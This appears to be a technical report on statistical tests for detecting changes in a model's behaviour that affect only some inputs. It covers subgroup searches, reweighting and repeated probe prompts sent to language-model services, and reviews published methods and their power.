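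Smoothness can partly make up for a shortage of data. If the conditional mean has s derivatives and the state has d dimensions, the error of the best local estimate shrinks roughly as n^(−s/(2s + d)). With two derivatives, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data in one dimension and 128 times as much in ten. With ten derivatives, it takes only 8 times as much in ten dimensions, because the analyst can use wider neighbourhoods when the function is very smooth.

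This is why the theory behind the marked CUSUM demands more derivatives as state variables are added. Mohr and Neumeyer require l + η > d, where l is a whole number that counts derivatives and η lies between 0 and 1. They also need a kernel of order r, meaning one that cancels all trends up to the power r − 1, with

r > (d/2)·(l + η)/(l + η − d).

Their assumptions involve derivatives of the conditional mean and of the state's density up to order l + 1 + r. A few derivatives are enough for one state variable, but the conditions imply at least 30 for ten. Kernels of such high order also rely on negative weights, which make estimates noisier, as in the jump test. Checking 30 derivatives of a refusal rate seems infeasible, and a rule with a sharp cut-off, like the one-hour pause in Claude Code, has no derivative at the cut-off.

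### From a jump point to a jump surface

With a single state variable, a jump happens at a point, and the analyst can try every candidate point. With two variables, the edge of an affected region is a curve, and with three it is a surface. These edges can take unlimited shapes, so every practical method restricts which ones it considers.

Lee and Wang (2019), in *Threshold Regression with Nonparametric Sample Splitting*, allow any sufficiently smooth curve in two variables. Their model is

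y = x′β + x′δ·1[q ≤ γ(s)] + noise,

where the indicator 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The coefficients of the linear relationship change by δ when q falls to the threshold γ(s) or below it, and the threshold itself depends on s. For refusals, q could be the length of a prompt and s the share of it that is computer code. To find the threshold at a given s, the analyst gives most weight to requests with similar values of s and tries every value of q. Repeating this for other values of s traces out the curve. Lee and Wang applied the method to satellite images of Dallas at night, where the curve is the edge of the metropolitan area. The method requires γ to have two derivatives and takes for granted that a change exists. They note that s could have several dimensions, but the analyst would then have to average over neighbourhoods in all of them, with the shortage of data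 described above.

A flat boundary avoids that averaging. In *Factor-Driven Two-Regime Regression* (Lee, Liao and colleagues, 2018), the regime depends on whether a weighted sum of several variables is positive, so the boundary is a plane. A plane can divide 1,000 points in ten dimensions in about 5 × 10²³ ways, too many to try them all. Lee, Liao and colleagues use a 0-or-1 variable to mark each observation's side of the plane, then apply *mixed-integer optimisation*, which can rule out many assignments at once. In their tests, computing time rose linearly with the number of observations but exponentially with the number of variables that define the plane. A faster version typically took about ten minutes for 1,000 observations and up to ten such variables, but it may miss the best solution.

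One example used monthly US unemployment figures from 1960 to 1996. When only the recent change in unemployment determined the regime, the model's regimes did not match the official recession dates in 19.3% of months. Adding an index built from 132 economic series reduced this to 10.4%. A test of the null hypothesis of no threshold gave a p-value of 0.002.

Yan and Chen (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Four-Regime Segmented Regression Models*, allow two planes, which divide the data into up to four regimes. They applied the model to air pollution in Beijing, where the effect of the weather depends on the wind and other conditions, and found that three or four regimes fitted well. The planes can represent some curved boundaries if the analyst adds squares of the variables. At least one of the variables that define each plane must be continuous, because otherwise many planes would divide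 the data in the same way.

Testing whether a plane exists at all raises the same difficulty as Hansen's threshold: under the null hypothesis, there is no true plane to estimate. The usual remedy is to take the largest statistic over all planes, but *Change-plane analysis in functional response quantile regression* (2025) notes that this search becomes challenging in high dimensions. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient subgroup testing in change-plane models*, average the squared statistics over all planes instead. A simplified version shows why this requires no search. If e_i is the residual of request i, and each plane's statistic is the sum of the residuals on one side, the average of the squared sums is

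Σ_i Σ_j w_ij e_i e_j,

where w_ij is the share of planes that put requests i and j together on that side. For planes through the origin, with all directions weighted equally, w_ij = 1/2 − θ_ij/(2π), where θ_ij is the angle between the two states. The analyst can compute this directly in any number of dimensions. The likely cost is lower power against a change that only a few planes would reveal, because the average includes all the others.

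One could in principle apply any of these methods to residuals from a baseline to find the edge of a drifting region, but this is untested. Planes are poorly suited to the task because enclosing a region on all sides in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 of them, or 11 in ten dimensions. One or two planes can describe a change that affects every prompt beyond some boundary, but not one confined to a small region.

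### A test cannot do without assumptions

The assumptions about planes and derivatives are strong, but a test that made no assumptions would be useless, as Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*. They consider two independent samples of states and scores, which for an operator would come from requests before and after an update. The null hypothesis is that scores at each state have the same distribution in both samples, although the mix of states may differ.

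Suppose the state and the score are both continuous variables, and a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every pair of distributions that satisfies the null hypothesis. Then its power is at most α against every alternative. At the 5% level, the test would detect any change, however large, at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds for any sample size and any number of state variables, including one.

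The first step of the proof is to restate the problem as a test of conditional independence. Let Z indicate whether a request came before or after the update. The distribution of scores given the state is the same in both periods exactly when the score and Z are *conditionally independent* given the state, meaning that once the state is known, the period gives no further information about the score. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that tests of conditional independence have no power without assumptions.

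He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, illustrate the reason with a variable whose thirtieth decimal place matters, and their example can be adapted to refusals. In the first case, an update raises the refusal rate from 2% to 12% at every state. In the second, the model never changes, but it refuses 2% of prompts if the thirtieth decimal place of the state is even and 12% if it is odd. If almost all prompts had an even digit there until the date of the update and an odd one afterwards, the two models' logs would look practically the same. The second case is only an input-mix change, so a valid 5% test may raise an alarm there at most 5% of the time, and it can therefore hardly do so more often in the first case. An analyst who thought of checking the thirtieth decimal place could tell the cases apart, but refusals could equally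 depend on the thirty-first. Shah and Peters showed that for any test and any real change, there is a null case that the test cannot distinguish from it.

Shah and Peters assume that each record's label is random, but an analyst comparing two periods has a fixed number of records from each, n_1 and n_2. To extend the result to this case, Lee, Cha and Kim imagine N randomly labelled records, with N at least twice n_1 + n_2. If there are enough records with each label, the analyst runs the two-sample test on the first n_1 with one label and the first n_2 with the other, and otherwise raises no alarm. This procedure is a valid test of conditional independence, so by Shah and Peters's result its power is at most α. For samples of equal size, the chance of having too few records with either label is at most 8/N, so the power of the two-sample test is at most α/(1 − 8/N). Since N can be arbitrarily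 large, the two-sample test's power is at most α.

One way around the theorem is to assume that the model's behaviour does not depend on details too fine to matter in practice, such as the thirtieth decimal place of a prompt's length. Mohr and Neumeyer, like Cui and colleagues, do this by requiring derivatives. The false-alarm guarantee then holds only if the model is as smooth as the analyst assumed.

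Another option is to use discrete states, such as the language of the prompt. The analyst can then shuffle the before-and-after labels among prompts in the same language and recompute the test statistic many times. If nothing has changed, the statistic from the real labels should look like those from the shuffles, whatever the distribution of scores. The test needs enough requests in each category, but ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 categories, and 30 define over a billion. An operator can keep the number of states small by sending the same set of prompts before and after an update.

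A random rollout works even with continuous states. If an operator assigns each request at random to the old or the new version, the mix of states is the same for both, so any difference in the joint distribution of states and scores comes from the model. Shuffling the version labels then gives a valid test without any smoothness assumptions. More generally, as He and colleagues discuss, the difficulty disappears when the distribution of one variable given the state is known. Comparing traffic from before and after a release does not have this advantage, because users' requests may have changed in the meantime.

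### Testing with a model of the scores and the dates

Lee, Cha and Kim also offer two practical methods. One turns any test of conditional independence into a comparison of two samples. The analyst draws a random number of records from each period, so that the period labels behave as if they had been random from the start, then shuffles the records and runs the test. With 1,000 records from each period and the settings in their experiments, the test uses about 1,890 of the 2,000 and discards the rest.

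A simple choice of test is Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure. The analyst fits one regression, f, that predicts the score from the state, and another, g, that predicts the probability that a request with this state arrived after the update. With Z equal to 1 after the update and 0 before it, each request contributes

R_i = (Y_i − f(X_i))·(Z_i − g(X_i)).

If the model has not changed, R_i averages zero. The test divides the mean of R_i by its standard error and compares the result with the normal distribution. The regressions can be random forests or other machine-learning methods that work with many variables, so the analyst doesn't need 100 requests in every small cube.

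But dilution still weakens the test. If the update shifts scores by d(x), the average of R_i is the average of g(x)(1 − g(x))d(x) over all requests. When each period supplies half the requests at every state, this equals p·d̄/4, a quarter of the shift in the pooled average. In the refusal example, by this report's calculation, the test would need about 34,000 requests per period, while the pooled comparison of two windows would need 42,000. Opposite shifts can also cancel out, though weighting requests by their state can prevent this.

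False alarms are a more practical worry. He et al. argue that these tests often fail on real problems because of errors in the regressions, not because of the thirtieth-decimal construction. Suppose f underestimates refusals of long prompts and g underestimates how much more common long prompts have become. Both factors in R_i then tend to be positive for long prompts, and the test reports a change in the model even if the model has not changed. In one of their simulations, a related kernel-based test with a target false-alarm rate of 5% gave false alarms in 21% of runs when it checked for dependence along the same variables that determined the average scores, and in 10% when it checked along different variables.

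Training the regressions on more data reduces false alarms. In a simulation with one conditioning variable, 1,000 training points kept false alarms under control, but with 200 they rose sharply at some settings. Choosing the setting with the most apparent power raised them further, because this tended to pick out patterns that the regression errors had created. If the number of test records grows while the regressions stay equally inaccurate, a false alarm becomes almost certain. An operator with millions of requests to test should therefore also keep refitting the regressions on larger samples.

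### Weighting one period to match the other

The second method corrects for changes in the input mix before comparing the periods. Let r(x) be the density of state x before the update divided by its density afterwards. If the model has not changed, weighting each later request by r(x) makes the joint distribution of states and scores match the earlier one.

In the refusal example without an update, prompts over 100,000 tokens grew from 6% to 8% of traffic at the expense of the shortest ones, and the average refusal rate rose from 4.28% to 5.04%. The correct weights are 6/8 = 0.75 for the longest prompts, 90/88 ≈ 1.02 for the shortest and 1 for the rest. The weighted average of the later requests is

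0.88·1.02·2% + 0.04·1·2% + 0.08·0.75·40% ≈ 4.28%,

so the apparent rise disappears.

With many continuous variables, the analyst has to estimate r, typically by training a classifier to predict which period a record comes from using only its state. An ordinary two-sample test can then compare the weighted data. Lee, Cha and Kim use either a kernel-based distance or a second classifier, which is given both states and scores and should do no better than chance if nothing has changed. In each round, they use 80% of the data to estimate r and the rest for testing, rotating the split so that every record is eventually tested.

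Their simulations had ten state variables. One scenario, run in two versions, raised scores by 0.5 at every state, with heavy-tailed noise. In the version with unbounded weights, the means of four variables also shifted by one standard deviation between the samples. In the other, all variables stayed within 0.5 of zero, which keeps r bounded. The table gives alarm rates at the 5% level over 500 runs with the largest sample size, 2,000. It includes Hu and Lei's rank test, which also weights by r but requires estimating a second ratio, for the scores given the state.

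| Test | False alarms, unbounded weights | Change detected | False alarms, bounded weights | Change detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised covariance | 4.4% | 70.2% | 6.0% | 93.0% |
| Weighted classifier | 2.4% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 99.0% |
| Weighted kernel distance | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Hu and Lei | 3.0% | 68.8% | 6.2% | 99.6% |

The weighted classifier and kernel distance detected almost nothing when the weights were unbounded, probably in part because a few requests with huge weights dominate the averages. By the standard formula for effective sample size, 1,000 weighted records in that setting carry about as much information as 18 unweighted ones. Hu and Lei's test did much better with unbounded weights, but it did worse than the other weighted tests in a scenario with very noisy scores. The generalised covariance measure also lost power in that scenario. Another conditional-independence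 test did well with the noisy scores but detected the change in none of the 500 runs for the last column of the table.

Lee, Cha and Kim also drew samples from a database of superconductors with 81 features. When a linear model estimated r, several of the weighted tests exceeded their 5% false-alarm target, particularly those based on classifiers. A more flexible model lowered these rates considerably. In the runs without a change, the scores were random draws unrelated to the features, so the tests did not have to account for a complicated relationship between the two, and they could perform worse on real traffic. The simulated shift of 0.5 affected every state, so the high detection rates in the table are little evidence that the tests would detect drift in a small region.

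### Asking where the two periods differ

The tests so far in these experiments give one answer for the whole input space. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, return the set of states at which the average score differs. They fit a smooth curve to each period, f_1 and f_2, and compute a margin of error for each curve at every state. The test reports a difference at x if

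|f_1(x) − f_2(x)| > B_1(x) + B_2(x),

which means that the two confidence bands do not overlap there. If each band contains its true curve at all states simultaneously with probability at least 97.5%, the chance of reporting even one state wrongly is at most 5%. The analyst therefore needs no further correction for searching over states. One version of the guarantee also holds at all times simultaneously and allows later inputs to depend on earlier outputs, as they do in a conversation.

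Massiani and colleagues get around the hardness theorem by assuming that the true curves belong to a known family of smooth functions and that the analyst can bound how sharply they vary. Analysts rarely know this bound, and the resulting bands tend to be very wide. In practice, Massiani and colleagues use narrower bootstrap bands, which performed well in their simulations but lack the guarantee.

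In one of those simulations, which resembles regional drift, the state had two dimensions, each sample had 100 points, and the two curves differed only in one region. When few points came from that region, the local test detected the difference more often than Hu and Lei's test, which combines all the data into one statistic. It did so even though Hu and Lei's test used the true densities instead of estimates. The local test avoids some of the dilution because observations far from x have little influence on the comparison at x.

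For the same reason, the test is limited by the shortage of data in high dimensions. The margins B_1(x) and B_2(x) are wide wherever there are few observations near x. With ten evenly spread state variables, observations are sparse almost everywhere, so the test would seldom raise a false alarm but would also miss most changes.

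## Reducing complex inputs to a state that can be tested

When an input has ten or more properties that might matter, almost every neighbourhood in the state space is nearly empty. One practical solution is to replace each input with a short summary, such as its language, its topic or a single number computed from it, and test for change along the summary. The hardness theorem still holds for the full input, so the result applies to a narrower question, and its usefulness depends mostly on the choice of summary.

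### What a summary blurs

Let V = s(X) be the summary of input X. Before an update, requests with summary value v have an average score of E[m_0(X) | V = v]. If the mix of inputs behind each value stays the same, the update moves that average by

δ(v) = E[d(X) | V = v].

The visible shift at v is therefore the average of d(X) over all inputs that share v, including those the update does not affect. If every affected input shifts by the same amount d, the visible shift equals d times the fraction of inputs with value v that are affected.

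Suppose an update shifts the scores of legal questions in Polish by one standard deviation and changes nothing else. These questions make up 0.8% of traffic, while all Polish prompts make up 4% and all legal questions 8%. Polish legal questions vary in length just as other prompts do. The table gives the shift an analyst would see with different summaries of the input. The last column gives the number of requests per window that a two-window comparison needs for 80% power, if the analyst already knows which group to check.

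| Group that the analyst compares | Share of traffic | Affected share of the group | Visible shift (standard deviations) | Requests per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100% | 0.8% | 0.008 | 245,000 |
| One of ten length bands | 10% | 0.8% | 0.008 | 2,450,000 |
| Legal questions | 8% | 10% | 0.1 | 19,600 |
| Polish prompts | 4% | 20% | 0.2 | 9,800 |
| Legal questions in Polish | 0.8% | 100% | 1 | 1,960 |

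Length is unrelated to this change, so splitting traffic by length is worse than not splitting it. Each length band shows the same tiny shift as the pooled average but has a tenth of the data. Language and topic are imperfect summaries, but splitting by either one removes most of the dilution. In general, if a group with a share q of the traffic contains the whole affected region, the test needs q times as many requests as the pooled test.

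A summary can also create false alarms. If Polish users start to send more legal questions, and the model has always refused those more often, the refusal rate for Polish prompts rises without any update to the model. A comparison by language cannot detect this change in the input mix because it happens within the language group. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect by attributing a change in a fixed model's average prediction to changes in the shares of subgroups. To exclude this effect, an analyst can average the baseline residuals in each group instead of the raw scores, provided that the baseline estimate m̂_0 is accurate for the full input.

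The best summary would be d(X) itself, because sorting requests by d(X) would group the most strongly affected ones at one end, with no unaffected requests among them. Nobody knows d(X) in advance, but an analyst can try to predict it.

### Sorting requests by predicted residual

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, developed a test of this kind to check whether a medical risk model is well calibrated in every subgroup, not only on average. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, among patients given a 30% risk of dying, about 30% should die. A patient's residual is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability p̂(X).

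They begin by splitting the patients into two parts. On one part, they train several machine-learning models to predict the residual from the patient's features. They then use these models to sort the patients in the other part, from the highest predicted residual to the lowest, and run a CUSUM down the list. If ĝ(X) is the predicted residual, the one-sided statistic is the largest value of

Σ (Y_i − p̂(X_i) − δ)·ĝ(X_i),

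where the sum runs over patients whose predicted residual is at least γ, and the search covers every positive cut-off γ and every residual model. Here δ is a tolerance: the test ignores subgroups in which the true risk exceeds the prediction by δ or less.

An invented example shows why the order matters. Before an update, a model refuses 1,000 prompts 2% of the time. After the update, it refuses 12% of the 50 prompts at the top of a learned list and still 2% of the rest. Over the first 50 prompts, the baseline predicts 1 refusal and the model makes about 6, an excess of 5 with a standard deviation of about 1. By the end of the list, the excess is still 5, but the standard deviation has grown to 4.4. The change is easy to detect after the first 50 prompts but hard to detect after all 1,000, and if the prompts were in random order, it would be hard to detect at any point.

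Without the split, the sorting would produce false alarms. A flexible model can memorise which patients happened to die despite a low predicted risk. It would place those patients at the top of the list, and the sum would climb even if p̂ were perfectly calibrated. The split prevents this because the model learns the order from one set of patients and the sum is computed on another, so chance deaths in the second set cannot influence the order.

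To set the threshold, Feng and colleagues draw artificial outcomes for the second group of patients with probability p̂(X) + δ and recompute the statistic many times. For a single split, this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its target with any sample size and any number of features. This guarantee is consistent with the hardness theorem because p̂ is a known function. Adding more residual models weakens the bound on power only slightly, since the bound depends on their number only through a logarithm. Using different kinds of residual model helped, because a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) was poor at finding the mistakes of another random forest, while kernel logistic regression, a smoother method, often found them.

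Feng and colleagues applied the test to a random forest that predicts death within a year from the records of a San Francisco hospital. In each of 40 repetitions, they trained the forest on 250,000 patients and audited it on 4,000 to 8,000, with a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. They report that the test's rejection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods, though their abstract claims only that power "more than doubled". The forest underestimated the risk of patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. One of the other methods also learned a residual model but summed over everyone whose predicted residual was positive, so most of the gain over that method must have come from the search for a cut-off.

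An analyst could look for drift by replacing p̂ with the baseline m̂_0 and auditing recent requests against it. This adaptation is new in this report and untested. The main difficulty is that m̂_0 is an estimate, so the strict guarantee no longer holds, and the test may detect the baseline's errors instead of a change in the model. A tolerance larger than those errors would prevent this, but the test would then miss small changes. The training part must also contain enough affected requests for a model to learn what they have in common. If the region share is 0.8%, a training part of 5,000 requests contains about 40 affected requests.

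### What it costs to search a list

A more transparent approach is to write down a list of candidate groups and test each one. Suppose the list has 1,000 groups, one of which matches the affected region exactly. A *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so each group gets 0.005% instead of 5%, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors. For a shift of one standard deviation, 80% power then requires

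2(4.06 + 0.84)² ≈ 48

affected requests per window. With p = 0.008, that is about 6,000 requests of ordinary traffic, or 14 hours' worth at 10,000 a day. Not knowing the region thus triples the 1,960 requests that an informed analyst needs, but the search still takes only a fortieth of the 245,000 that the pooled test needs. Even with a million candidates, the figure would be just 9,900. If the change were instead a rise in refusals from 2% to 12%, a search over 1,000 groups would need about 39,000 requests, because a refusal indicator is noisy compared with a shift of that size.

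This arithmetic assumes the region is on the list. If the closest candidate to "legal questions in Polish" is "Polish prompts", the same search needs 30,000 requests. A longer list therefore usually helps, as long as it adds groups that could plausibly behave differently.

Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, build the list automatically. Their method, DriftInspector, takes every combination of attribute values that covers at least 1% of the training data, for example women under 36 who work in the private sector. In a standard census dataset with 14 attributes, this gives 192,099 overlapping groups. For each group, DriftInspector compares the model's accuracy in a reference window with its accuracy in the current one:

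t = |μ_R − μ_C| / √(ν_R + ν_C),

where μ is the estimated accuracy and ν the variance of that estimate. It raises an alarm if t exceeds 5 in any group. A Bonferroni correction for 192,099 tests would give a threshold of 5.15. Giobergia and colleagues instead arrived at 5 by checking which value worked best on that dataset, so the agreement is partly luck.

The DriftInspector experiment simulated drift by reversing the correct answers for records in a randomly chosen subgroup of the census data, and compared windows of about 4,000 records. Across subgroups of all sizes, DriftInspector missed 14.6% of the drifts and had a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. DDM and ADWIN, which monitor only the overall error rate, missed 25.3% and 45.4% of the drifts, respectively. DriftInspector's advantage came from small subgroups, since most methods were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up at least 10% of the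 data.

In a second experiment, they blurred photographs of faces from one subgroup, and the miss rates were 1.8%, 12.1% and 24.3%, respectively. Blurring changes the inputs rather than the model, so this result is weaker evidence about detecting model updates. The threshold also has no theoretical justification. On one simulated stream where drift affected all the data, DriftInspector gave false alarms in 45% of runs without drift and missed 56% of the drifts, although the global detectors did no better overall.

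An alarm from such a search points to a set of related groups. In one of the photograph experiments, the blurred subgroup was defined by four attributes, including wavy hair and lipstick, and ranked only 17th by t. Many of the higher-ranked groups had the same four attributes plus one or two more. An operator reading the list would have a good idea of which inputs were affected, but wouldn't know the subgroup's exact boundary.

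### Testing one learned subgroup

SHIFT combines a search for subgroups with the split that Feng and colleagues use, and compares two datasets directly. Its creators, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, require the analyst to make two choices in advance: a tolerance τ, below which a loss of accuracy doesn't matter, and a minimum subgroup size ε. The null hypothesis for what they call an outcome shift is that

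E_1[Z_1(X) − Z_0(X) | X in A] ≤ τ

for every subgroup A that makes up at least a share ε of both datasets. Z_0(x) and Z_1(x) are the model's expected errors at state x in the old and new data, and E_1 averages over the new data. In the terms used for drift, Z_1 − Z_0 is d. Both errors refer to the same x, so a change in the input mix does not count. SHIFT has a separate test for losses of accuracy that come from the mix.

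Testing every possible subgroup is impossible, so SHIFT tests only one. It uses part of the data (half, in most of the experiments) to estimate Z_0 and Z_1 with machine learning. The candidate subgroup is the set of inputs where the estimated difference exceeds τ. SHIFT then tests this candidate on the rest of the data, correcting for errors in the estimates. Testing one candidate avoids the need to correct for multiple tests, but finding it leaves less data for the test, and the test can miss a change if the candidate is poor. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the sample is large and the machine-learning estimates are reasonably good.

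In a simulation with ten variables and 2,000 records per dataset, the change affected only the 7.8% of records with extreme values of one variable. Overall accuracy fell by half a percentage point. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of runs, a kernel test of conditional independence in 26%, and a kernel test of the joint distribution in 6%. The intervals around these figures are wide (42% to 70% for SHIFT), but the ranking seems clear enough.

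Singh and colleagues recommend setting ε so that the smallest subgroup has at least 100 records. For a region with 0.8% of traffic, that means 12,500 requests in each period, about twice what the search over 1,000 groups requires. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is based on a rule of thumb and the second assumes a shift of one standard deviation.

One of Singh and colleagues' real examples resembles a fault that an operator would want to find. A model that predicts readmission to hospital lost 6.1 percentage points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. SHIFT identified a subgroup, 41.8% of the new patients, in which a difference in the mix of patients lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. It also identified one variable, the number of emergency visits, as a likely source. Singh and colleagues then discovered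 that the two hospitals' software extracted this number differently. After they corrected this, the test for a change in the mix was no longer significant.

In the other example, a model trained on people in Nebraska predicted who in Louisiana had public health insurance. Its accuracy was 13.7 points lower there on average and 19.4 points lower in the subgroup that SHIFT identified, which made up half the data. Retraining the model for everyone raised its overall score from 69.2 to 73.0, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while updating it only for the affected subgroup raised it to 74.8. Retraining for everyone also made predictions worse for one group.

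Both examples compare two places instead of two dates, and the affected subgroups are very large. An average over all inputs would have revealed these accuracy losses without a search for subgroups, so the examples are better evidence that SHIFT can explain a change than that it can detect one that affects few inputs.

### One detector for each cluster

The methods so far compare two blocks of data. To monitor a stream, an operator can divide the input space into clusters once and run a standard detector on each. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) does this with k-means, which assigns each record to the nearest of k centres. Each cluster's ADWIN detector receives only the errors made on that cluster's records. An alarm from any detector triggers retraining of the model on recent data.

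They compared this with a single ADWIN for the whole stream. Averaged over three classification datasets, a random forest was 78.6% accurate with cluster detectors and 77.0% with the global one. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, did better with the global detector, at 72.4% against 71.0%. The cluster detectors did better for seven of the eleven types of model. The study's reported reduction of up to 75% in retraining is relative to a model that retrains on every batch. Compared with global ADWIN, the cluster version retrained the random forest on more than twice as many records, 3,933 against 1,649. Each of its updates also included the previous batch, which the global version left out, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the extra data.

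Cabrera Martin and colleagues also tried five detectors assigned to random subsets of the features. For almost every model, the results matched those of the single global detector to the last digit, because all five received the same stream of errors from all records. Adding detectors helps only if each one receives different requests.

A more basic limitation for detecting updates is that the study changes only the mix of inputs. It reorders ordinary datasets so that records from one cluster arrive before records from the next, but the correct answer for a given record never changes. An operator looking for an update would therefore count any alarm as false. How well cluster detectors find regional drift remains an open question. By the same arithmetic as for a list of groups, they should do well when a cluster matches the affected region, and poorly when the region is a small part of one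 cluster or spreads across several.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, divides the problem by type of harm instead of by cluster. It runs several monitors side by side, and any one of them can trigger an update. One tracks the overall distribution of the text, using short sequences of characters. Others track the share of comments that attack people for their identity, the model's uncertainty, and the share of comments that are toxic but the model lets through.

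In comments from a news-site platform, the distance between the text distributions of 2017 and earlier data was 0.0775, far below the alarm threshold of 0.30. But the share of identity attacks had risen by 3.25 percentage points and the rate of missed toxic comments had risen by 1.23 points, both above their monitors' thresholds of 0.5 points. A monitor of the whole text stream would have missed these changes, which matter a great deal to a moderator.

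However, this result depends heavily on the thresholds. When Xin and colleagues moved a classifier to a quite different dataset of hate speech written to fool such systems, the text monitor still raised no alarm, at 0.28. By contrast, the threshold of 0.5 points for missed toxic comments is very low. If both batches contained 6,500 comments, as the later one did, chance alone would push the monitor over the threshold in about one comparison in eight. An increase in identity attacks is also a change in what people write, not in how the classifier responds. Even the share of missed toxic comments can rise with an unchanged classifier, because more of the comments are toxic.

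### Grouping prompts sent to language models

Prompts don't come with columns such as age or occupation, so an analyst has to construct the groups. The simplest way is to label each prompt by topic. In the refusal study described earlier, Dai and colleagues follow OpenAI's moderation tool, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek across hundreds of social issues, and conclude that such tracking can reveal a company's unannounced policy changes. The study compares behaviour over time within groups of prompts, as detecting regional drift requires.

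A formal test for each topic would need a lot of data, though. The 421 topics average between seven and eight pages each. Suppose a model repeated all seven pages on a topic in one run and refused all seven in the next. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.0006 for this reversal. The Bonferroni threshold for 421 topics is 0.00012, so the change would not count as significant. An analyst would have to combine related topics or use several runs on each side of the suspected change.

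Topic may also be the wrong way to divide prompts. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clustered language models' internal activations on mathematics problems. Asking for a different solution method moved a problem to another cluster in 60% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. If an update damaged one method of reasoning, the affected prompts would be spread across many topics and, by the averaging formula, each topic would show only a small part of the shift.

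Rewording a prompt can also change its cluster. In seven of the eight models, between 70% and 84% of paraphrased problems stayed in their original cluster, and in the eighth only 48% did. If a quarter of the prompts in the affected cluster are misassigned and unaffected by the update, the observed shift falls by a quarter, and the test needs almost 80% more prompts from that cluster.

Embeddings can be used to form groups without labels. Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to online comments, each represented by 768 numbers, and compared a toxicity classifier's accuracy on comments that mention women with its accuracy on the rest. The average difference was only 1.3 percentage points, but the test found evidence of a subgroup, making up at least 5% of the comments, in which differences in content reduced accuracy by more than 5 points. These comments tended to discuss politics, race and identity.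 There was no sign that the correct label for a given text differed between the two sets (p = 0.83). This example also compares two kinds of text at one time. An operator could run the same test on prompts from before and after an update, but the example gives little indication of how much power the test would have.

The embedding should represent the prompt, not the answer, because a change in the model's behaviour can move its answers to a different cluster. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) found that embeddings of model outputs form distinct clusters by task even without task labels, with a further cluster of generic, template-like responses that recurs across tasks. Suppose refusals also form their own cluster, and an update makes a model refuse more legal questions. The newly refused questions move into the refusal cluster, where the refusal rate is 100% both before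 and after the update. The legal cluster keeps only the questions that the model still answers, so its refusal rate doesn't rise either. A comparison within clusters would miss the change, although the refusal cluster would have grown.

The analyst should assign prompts to groups with a tool that stays the same throughout monitoring. If the groups are clusters of the monitored model's activations, an update to the model can move an unchanged prompt from one cluster to another. A separate embedding model, frozen at the time of the baseline, avoids this problem.

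Yes-or-no questions about the prompt are easier to interpret than embeddings. The betting monitor of Zhou and colleagues uses such questions, but it tests whether the answers become more or less common over time in the whole stream. An analyst could instead use the questions to define groups and compare the model's scores within each group before and after an update. Twenty questions, taken singly and in pairs, define 800 groups, so the correction for multiple tests would be slightly milder than in the example with 1,000 candidates.

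## Repeated test prompts for language-model services

Every method so far relies on the requests that users happen to send. A tester can instead write a *probe*, a fixed test prompt, and send it to the service repeatedly. Because the prompt stays the same, a change in the input mix cannot explain a change in the answers, as with the frozen Wikipedia pages that Dai and colleagues used. Probing also doesn't require the provider's logs, so customers and researchers can do it.

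### Testing one prompt against itself

By repeating a test prompt, a tester can collect any number of answers at exactly the same state, before and after a suspected change, without smoothing over neighbouring states.

Suppose a tester sends a prompt ten times before an update and ten times after it. The model refuses none of the first ten and five of the second ten. If nothing has changed, the five refusals are equally likely to be any five of the 20 answers. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five answers from 20, 252 have all five after the update and another 252 have all five before it. The probability of a split this lopsided is 504/15,504, or 3.3%, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm. For a score such as answer length, the tester shuffles the "before" and "after" labels many times, as in the earlier test for discrete states.

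This *permutation test* doesn't assume that the refusal rate varies smoothly from prompt to prompt. The hardness theorem doesn't rule out the test, because it concerns continuous states, which practically never repeat. But the test's result applies only to the prompt the tester sent.

### Comparing whole answers

Refusals are easy to count, but most changes to a model affect the wording of its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by the number of positions at which both have the same character. If the average similarity is A among the old answers, B among the new ones and C between old and new, the statistic for that prompt is

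A + B − 2C.

The statistic for each prompt is close to zero if both sets of answers come from the same model, and positive if answers are more similar within each period than between periods. The test averages this statistic over all prompts.

In simulations with 25 Wikipedia passages and about ten continuations of each, a version of the test that compares tokens had a median power of 77.4%. The changes included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 *endpoints* (one provider's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. A tester can also use a service's own earlier answers as the reference, instead of the published weights.

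The test result depended on the choice of prompts. Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed with Wikipedia and chat prompts but failed with coding prompts. Fireworks' version passed only with Wikipedia prompts. Gao and colleagues suggest that coding and chat prompts, which demand more knowledge, may be more sensitive to changes like quantisation. The answers to those prompts were also longer, which may explain part of the difference.

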